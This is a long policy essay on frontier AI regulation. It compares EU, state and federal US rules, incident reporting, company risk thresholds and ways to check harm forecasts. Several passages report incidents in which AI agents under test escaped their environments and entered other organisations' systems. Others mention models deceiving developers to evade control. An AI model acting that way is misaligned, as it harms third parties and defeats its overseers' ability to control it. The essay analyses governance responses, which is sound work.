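Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to test models, restrict their sale and fine developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The fixed sum is higher for any company with turnover below €500 million. A developer with turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined 15% of it, five times the maximum share for a large company. Under the Act, the Commission must consider how serious an infringement was and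 how long it lasted, so an actual fine can be much lower.

The EU has delayed its rules for more ordinary harms. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that amendments in July postponed the main requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 or later. The Commission can therefore act now on a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but it can't enforce the requirements on hiring tools until then.

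### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission may soon use its new powers for the first time. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that it is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The cases concern the summer's incidents, in which AI agents left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission confirms only that it has asked both companies for information and is assessing their replies.

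*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but that the EU's AI Office found them insufficient. The Office's questions cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bloomberg's sources say it also wants to know whether the agents hit any EU-based organisations.

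Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents because they happened during research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it does not apply here because these agents attacked real systems. That argument looks weak, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and Anthropic believed this exercise was a simulation.

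A better argument is that the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from release and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It would also be hard to claim the exemption for a model that was already on the market at the time. The incidents involved several models, including one that Anthropic used only for internal research, so the answer may differ by model.

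Timing could also matter because, although the duties have applied to new models since August 2025, the known OpenAI and Anthropic incidents all happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

If the lawyers are right, these duties begin only when a model is released to the market, which is too late because it can do damage before then. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

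The requests for information are easy to justify because they put little burden on the companies and the intrusions were real. A large fine would need more evidence. For a company with €10 billion in sales, the maximum would be €300 million, far more than any damage made public so far. But a fine based only on that damage would reward luck, because an agent that breaks into a careless company's database could have broken into a hospital's. The Commission should therefore consider how careless the testing was and how much worse the result could easily have been.

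### The three state laws

Large developers in California must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Much of this codifies what big companies already claim to do, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, so the added cost for them is probably small. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU.

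New York's law was originally tougher, and the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary on that summer's state bills describes legislators as already moving from liability towards transparency. New York's governor negotiated amendments before signing, and IAPP's *The new frontier* describes the final law as neatly aligned with California's.

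The amendments removed the one provision that tied a heavy burden directly to danger. A developer can now find that its model is dangerous, describe the problem honestly and release it anyway, as long as its own framework allows the release.

Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, whether or not the company's models have done anything worrying. *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*, a June 2026 piece advocating for startups, objects that nobody has the infrastructure to do such audits credibly. That is a fair concern for the first few years, but few companies would pay for auditors to develop the skills if no law required audits.

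Suppose two companies each have $2 billion in revenue and a model that took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. One model fails every hacking test, while the other breaks into a well-protected network. The state laws give both companies the same basic duties. A third company earns $50 million and offers a downloadable model that took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and also breaks into the network. This company has no duties under the state laws, although its model may be the most dangerous of the three. The EU would presume that all three models pose a systemic risk, and would expect more testing of the two that can hack.

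The burden also jumps when a company's annual revenue reaches $500 million. If the strictest rules cost $14 million a year, as in the invented example in an earlier section, a company that had just crossed that line would have to spend 2.8% of its revenue on them.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and defends their general approach, calling compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting such laws into practice, adds that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. Both arguments are persuasive for laws this light, because a poor match between burden and danger doesn't matter much when the burden is mostly paperwork.

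Matching burden to severity will matter more if the burden grows. In November 2026 Governor Newsom proposed emergency authority to shut down AI systems, baseline safety standards and compulsory outside oversight. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he also wants to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Applying measures like these to every model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be much harder to defend than asking for a report.

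Having three laws burdens developers less than it might seem to. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), each lets developers meet some of its duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. But Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive law, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge some state laws.

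### The federal proposals

Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original July version varied its requirements with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models. Schiff had called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one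 of the most promising suggestions in September, and wanted a law to require them everywhere (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency authority would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

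Liability matches burden to severity better than any other measure here, because a developer whose model does no damage pays nothing. It works well for an agent that deletes a company's records, but badly for an epidemic whose damage no developer could pay for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different blueprint, argues that liability for severe harms would attach consequences to breaching the other duties, but that the hardest part is turning the principle into a workable standard.

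The SAFE draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Regulators could use this power before any test had shown a danger, so it is probably the most precautionary part of the three bills.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's threshold for a catastrophe. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Registered evaluators would examine the models, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

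| Law or bill | What triggers it | Main requirements | Main costs to developers | Does the burden rise with demonstrated risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate models, reduce risks, secure models | Testing and safeguards; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, for testing and safeguards |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; strictest rules from $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Mostly documents; fines up to $1 million per violation | Only if the company's framework says so |
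| New York RAISE Act | As California | Close to California's | Close to California's, with higher fines for repeat violations | As California |
| Illinois SB 315 | As California | Close to California's, plus a yearly audit | Documents and auditors' fees | As California; the audit is fixed |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer's size (July version) | Independent evaluation | Evaluation; a possible block | Yes, if the government blocks a model |
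| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Approval before release | Review and delay for every such model | Partly; even safe models need approval |
| SAFE AI draft | Internal use or release of an advanced model | Government testing and safety standards | Testing, delay and liability | Yes, through blocks and liability |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluations; a block needs an imminent catastrophic risk | Independent evaluation | Evaluators' fees | Only at the extreme |

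*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a narrower bill from July that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. This should be fairly cheap for a company that runs a model on its own servers, but a developer can't do it for copies that people have already downloaded.

### Approval before release, or proof in court?

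Schiff's MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft put the burden of proof on opposite sides. The MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until it is approved. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Requiring approval could delay or block safe models, while the court test could let dangerous ones through.

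Suppose that developers want to release 40 advanced models a year, and two of them are dangerous. Approval delays every model by a month, at a cost of $50 million each. It stops 90% of the dangerous models but also blocks 5% of the safe ones, at $500 million each. The court test blocks no safe models but stops only 20% of the dangerous ones. The figures are invented:

| Yearly average | Approval before release | Proof in court |
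|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Safe models blocked | 1.9 | 0 |
| Cost of delay | $2 billion | $0 |
| Cost of blocking safe models | $950 million | $0 |

Approval stops 1.4 additional dangerous models for $2.95 billion, or about $2.1 billion each. It is therefore the better system only if releasing a dangerous model would do more than $2.1 billion of harm on average. If reviewers worked alongside the developer and caused no delay, this threshold would fall to about $680 million.

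The word "imminent" could make the court test very hard to meet. Even a model that passed Righetti's two thresholds would raise the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic only to about 1%. A judge might reasonably refuse to call that imminent, and the model would stay on the market. Much would depend on how the final text defined the word and how courts read it, but a test based on imminence will tend to miss rare catastrophes, which are the main reason for having such a power.

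*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. It adds that MONITOR, by contrast, would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

The best argument for involving a court is that officials can abuse a power to block products. They could use a safety review as a respectable excuse to delay a company that had criticised the government, or to protect one with good connections. A judge would at least make them produce evidence.

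Approval can also become a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology says that an approval requirement binds only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models. If five developers each released four models a year and a proper review took one team two months, the agency would need 40 team-months a year, or at least four teams. With two teams, it could review only 12 of the 20 models and would have to delay the rest or approve them without a proper review.

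A law could combine the two approaches by letting the regulator delay a release for 30 days based on test results and requiring a judge's approval for any longer delay. The judge could ask whether the expected harm was large rather than whether it was imminent. Approval before release makes most sense for downloadable models, because nobody can recall them. A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, so letting the regulator act after release would often be enough.

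None of these release rules would necessarily have prevented the summer's incidents, which happened during testing. The SAFE draft's tests before internal use come closer to doing so, but even government tests can go wrong, as UK AISI's did.

### Companies' own if-then commitments

Before any law required it, several AI companies promised to tie safeguards to test results. In these if-then commitments, a company names a dangerous ability, chooses tests for it, and says what it will do if a model has that ability. Anthropic's CB-1 level for chemical and biological weapons works this way, as do OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels.

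In principle, this matches burden to danger much better than a computing threshold does, because a large model that can't help with weapons doesn't need the safeguards. Murray and colleagues make the usual criticism that these thresholds measure ability rather than risk, so they ignore how the company releases the model. Such a threshold also takes effect all at once, although danger usually rises gradually.

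*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the 2024 paper on choosing a baseline, sensibly recommends that a company first decide how much risk is tolerable, use that to help set its ability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds in its decisions. Suppose a company will tolerate 100 added deaths a year. It estimates that each percentage point by which a model raises science graduates' success in the laboratory would add 500 deaths a year if anyone could use the model, but only 20 if the company vetted customers. The threshold should then be a gain of 0.2 percentage points for an open release and 5 points for a restricted one. Both death estimates would be rough, but outsiders could at least see where the thresholds came from.

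A more practical weakness is that companies write the rules, run many of the tests and judge the results. They can also change the rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would first check that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and would announce it publicly.

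SB 53 makes these commitments partly binding because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but each developer still chooses what to promise. A cautious developer that sets low thresholds therefore takes on a heavier legal burden than a reckless one that sets high thresholds, the reverse of what a proportionate law should do. Minimum standards, such as those in the SAFE draft, would fix much of this problem.

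### Why use proxies at all?

Computing power and revenue have some advantages as legal thresholds. A developer can estimate both before it trains a model, whereas test results arrive too late for some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft during training. Both figures are also easy to check, and everyone who checks them gets roughly the same answer.

If a bad test result brings heavy legal duties, the company that looks hardest for dangers faces the heaviest burden, and its rivals learn to test with weak scaffolding and small budgets. Duties based on the size of the training run don't create this incentive, because poor testing doesn't change that size.

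A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper proposes regulating large developers as companies, instead of basing rules on the features of particular models. The United States already regulates banking and insurance this way, and products in those industries also change quickly. This approach avoids the need to keep updating a computing threshold, but it would still miss a small company with a dangerous downloadable model.

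Maldonado prefers a definition based on abilities, which CAISI would update as the technology advances. This would track danger more closely, but a model would have to be tested before anyone knew whether the law covered it. A computing threshold is probably the best way to decide which models to test, as long as crossing it only requires developers to run the tests and share the results. Safeguards should then depend on those results and on how the developer plans to release the model. The regulator should also be able to extend the law to a model below the threshold that scores high on tests of dangerous abilities, as the Commission already can.

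## How would we learn that an estimate was wrong, and change the rule?

A regulator can check an estimate of harm by comparing it with the harm that follows. For most AI harms this isn't possible yet, because nobody has good records of how much harm AI does or how much people use it. Better reporting could supply much of this information for frequent harms, but regulators need indirect evidence, such as near misses, to check estimates for rare catastrophes.

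### Where the evidence would come from

We can best check an estimate in dollars against crime losses and insurance claims. Police figures may show how much criminals stole, but seldom whether they used AI. Insurers have a good reason to find out, because they pay for the damage. However, *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their exposure to AI-related claims. An insurer that doesn't cover a loss has little reason to record it. Lawsuits are a poor substitute, because the number of cases depends on how the legal market responds to AI as well as on the harm (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026).

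Hospitals already track injuries to patients, but most electronic health records don't show when AI influenced a decision. Even if they did, a hospital would have to choose what to divide the injuries by. Santoro proposes counting the AI system's outputs, the decisions clinicians make with its help, or the patient visits in which it plays some part. The same ten injuries might be one per 100,000 outputs, one per 5,000 decisions or one per 2,000 visits. Whichever rate it used, the hospital would need a comparison with patients treated without AI to show that AI caused the injuries.

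Monitoring by AI companies provides the most direct evidence of misuse, because they can see it in their users' conversations. But a company finds more misuse when it looks harder, so its count can rise while actual misuse falls. The count may also include harm that the company prevented.

### What incident databases count

The best-known public collections of AI incidents rely on news reports. People assemble the AI Incident Database by hand. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers more reports and contains more duplicates. One entry can describe a single death or a warning about thousands of conversations.

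Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, describe criticism that the AI Incident Database's reliance on the media limits what people can learn from it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that big companies in English-speaking countries get more coverage. Slow harms get less coverage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone would report. Reports also increase when AI is in the news, then may fall as AI becomes routine and journalists lose interest.

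Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw total mixes three things: how often people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often each use does harm. If the total doubles, any of the three could be responsible. They tried to separate them for American conversations about suicide and self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them:

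| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Cases in the OECD monitor, after removing duplicates and general reports | 1 | 4 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The very large increase in the first row comes almost entirely from two general reports, one of which is OpenAI's own statement about its users. The estimates in the lower rows suggest that chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses rose by two thirds. A company could therefore truthfully report that chatbots had become safer while a public health agency, also truthfully, reported more bad responses.

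Mengesha and colleagues have only medium confidence in this result. A particular problem is that they took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's figures for "challenging" conversations and applied it to all such conversations, on every company's chatbot. A regulator would want to check the estimate's assumption that results from hard cases also hold in ordinary use.

They also looked for trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams, and concluded that the data could not support one for either. Attackers don't announce themselves, and most failed attacks go unreported. Self-driving cars are the main exception. American regulators require crash reports and can find out how far the cars have driven, so they can calculate crashes per million miles.

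In November 2026 the Wharton business school published *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026), which calls for a standardized, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Standard definitions would make it much harder for one collection to list four cases where another lists thousands. Independent checks would discourage companies from lowering their totals by not looking for harms. Regulators would still need usage figures, which for chatbots only the companies have.

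### What companies have to report

California, New York and the EU all require some developers to report incidents. The EU column covers the most advanced general-purpose models, with deadlines from the code of practice:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they must report | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and some deception of the developer | Nearly the same list | Serious incidents, including a single death |
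| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline in the code's basic scheme |
| Do near misses count? | Only some deception | Only some deception | The deadlines cover serious incidents only |

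New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is stricter than it looks, because New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the clock once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In Europe, BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Reasonable suspicion that a model caused the infrastructure disruption is enough to start the clock, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Developers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

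The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, but the state laws mostly leave them out. Under SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's original bill was broader. The New York State Senate text covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including, according to National Law Review, critical failures of technical controls.

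The original wording might well have covered the intrusions of summer 2026, when models under test entered real systems. The final wording probably wouldn't, since nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. There may be many more such cases. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong.

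Leaving out near misses is a serious mistake, because they're the only frequent evidence about rare disasters. Suppose one near miss in 4,000 becomes a catastrophe, and near misses rise from 20 to 80 a year. The yearly chance of a catastrophe then rises from 0.5% to 2%. A regulator who counts near misses could notice the increase within a year or two, while one who waits for catastrophes will probably see none in 30 years. Tens of thousands of individual reports would overwhelm a small agency, so a law could require full reports only when a model reaches a real outside system, and yearly totals for all other near misses.

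Outsiders will learn little from the reports companies do file. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't get California's reports through records requests, and even the versions shared with legislators may be redacted to protect trade secrets. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028. Mengesha and colleagues say that the EU's reports go to different authorities and that no one is required to combine or publish them.

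### Testing whether developers understand their models

A regulator can also check a developer's judgement before release. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for GovAI, proposes "prediction evaluations", which would work like this:

1. The developer submits a model and its test results.
2. The regulator writes new tests of the same kind of task, with more varied conditions.
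3. The developer reads a description of the new tests and predicts whether the model will pass each one, without being able to run them.
4. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator scores the predictions.

If the developer predicts only 52 out of 100 test results correctly, it apparently doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or delay the release. But 50% isn't always the right baseline. If the model passes 90 of the 100 tests, anyone who predicts a pass every time will score 90%. Chan suggests a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size, which would deal with this problem.

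Underestimating a model is usually the more dangerous mistake, but a regulator who punishes it heavily will lead developers to exaggerate. Chan therefore suggests grading the reasoning behind a prediction as well as the prediction itself. Chan also admits that running more tests might be simpler and just as useful, and that perhaps nobody can make these predictions well.

The idea seems worth trying because it gives an answer in days. But it only checks whether results on one test can be predicted from another. A developer could predict every test correctly without knowing how many criminals will use the model. OpenAI's replay of old conversations goes further for everyday misbehaviour, because the company compares its forecasts with real traffic.

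### Checking a forecast of losses

A numerical forecast is much easier to prove wrong than a forecast that damage will rise "significantly". Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, analysts can easily review the model.

Suppose a risk model predicts that AI will raise losses from one type of ransomware from $20 million a year to $200 million. The actual figure turns out to be $22 million. This could happen in at least two ways:

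| | Before | Forecast | Few criminals use AI | Defences improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 40,000 | 11,000 | 40,000 |
| Success rate | 2% | 4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Average loss | $100,000 | $125,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Total loss | $20 million | $200 million | $22 million | $22 million |

If few criminals use AI, the forecast was wrong about their interest or their access to good models. If defences have improved, the forecast was right about the number of attacks, and a government that relaxed its security rules could soon face the predicted $200 million in harm. So the regulator has to check each number in the forecast as well as the total.

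Because a few huge attacks can cause most of the losses, the regulator should compare the result with the risk model's range for a single year rather than with the average. A tenfold rise wouldn't prove the forecast right, since losses can grow for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Why a successful safeguard can look like a false alarm

Suppose 100 people try to use a model for an attack and a filter stops 95 of them. The public sees five attacks, the same number it would see if there were no filter and only five people had tried. Anyone who looks only at the attacks may decide the danger was exaggerated and remove the filter, which could lead to 100 attacks.

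Records of blocked requests help tell the two situations apart, although some of those requests come from researchers and curious people. Comparison with a similar model that has no filter also helps. If attacks rise among that model's users, the filter was probably working. A government can create such a comparison by applying a rule to some developers a few months before others, if the delay isn't dangerous.

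An agency could also use this argument to defend a useless rule forever, by taking credit for every disaster that doesn't happen. The agency should have to say in advance what it expects to see if the rule works, such as a certain number of blocked attempts that investigators confirm were malicious.

### The comparison with drug safety

Medicine regulators have to approve drugs before they know all the dangers. A new drug is usually tested on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then perhaps a few thousand, so trials can miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of including no cases. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will be seriously harmed.

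Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but as with AI incident databases, many cases go unreported and publicity increases the number of reports. However, prescription records show roughly how many people took the drug, and researchers can use health records to compare them with similar patients who didn't.

The response can also grow with the evidence. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999. A large trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among Vioxx users than among people taking an older drug. The label changed in 2002 to include this finding, and the manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger. The system worked, but slowly, and millions of people took the drug in the meantime.

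A regulator could treat a hosted AI model similarly. After a worrying signal, it might start with a warning to users, then move to stricter filters, access for vetted customers only, and finally withdrawal. The EU already has powers at both ends of this range. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information and recalls of models among the Commission's enforcement actions.

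The comparison with drugs fails for models that people can download. When a company withdraws a drug, pharmacies return their stock and patients eventually run out of pills. A downloaded model keeps working, and anyone who has it can copy it. Patients also have a reason to report side effects, because they are the ones harmed, while people who misuse a model want to hide what they did.

Developers of downloadable models could get some of the benefit by offering each model only on their own servers for the first six months. They would see how people used it while they could still withdraw it. This would miss criminals who waited for the download, and safeguards on the servers might hide what people would do without them.

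### Building changes into the law

A review date requires officials to look at a rule again, but the rule stays if they do nothing. An expiry clause ends the rule unless legislators renew it. Expiry suits a heavy restriction based on weak evidence, because supporters have to show that its benefits still outweigh its burdens. Expiry is risky for a rule against an irreversible harm, since a divided legislature could let the protection lapse without anyone deciding that the danger had passed. An emergency extension of a few months would reduce that risk.

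By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. According to the text in AGORA, the factors it must consider include how easily developers can work out whether the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. These are sensible factors, but the list does not include how much harm the covered models have done. The review also leaves out the threshold of 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion. New York's yearly report can recommend changes to any part of its law, and Pozza and colleagues note that the new office can write additional reporting rules itself.

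Adjustable thresholds are quicker to update, because a regulator can change them without waiting for a new law. The EU lets the Commission do this with its computing threshold. Companies may reasonably complain that they can't plan around a number that keeps changing, so the law should limit how far and how often the regulator can change it.

The EU has also shown that legislators can revise an AI law quickly. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The ban came while several regulators were investigating sexualised images made with X's Grok, so it looks like a response to visible harm. The delay was meant to leave time for guidelines and technical standards. The Commission wanted to tie the new dates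 to when the standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for and will apply even if the standards are late.

Legislators could tie changes to evidence of harm in the same way. For example, a law might relax customer vetting if two independent laboratory trials found little uplift, and tighten it if confirmed attempts at misuse doubled. The triggers should not depend only on developers' own reports, or a company could escape a costly rule by not looking for incidents.
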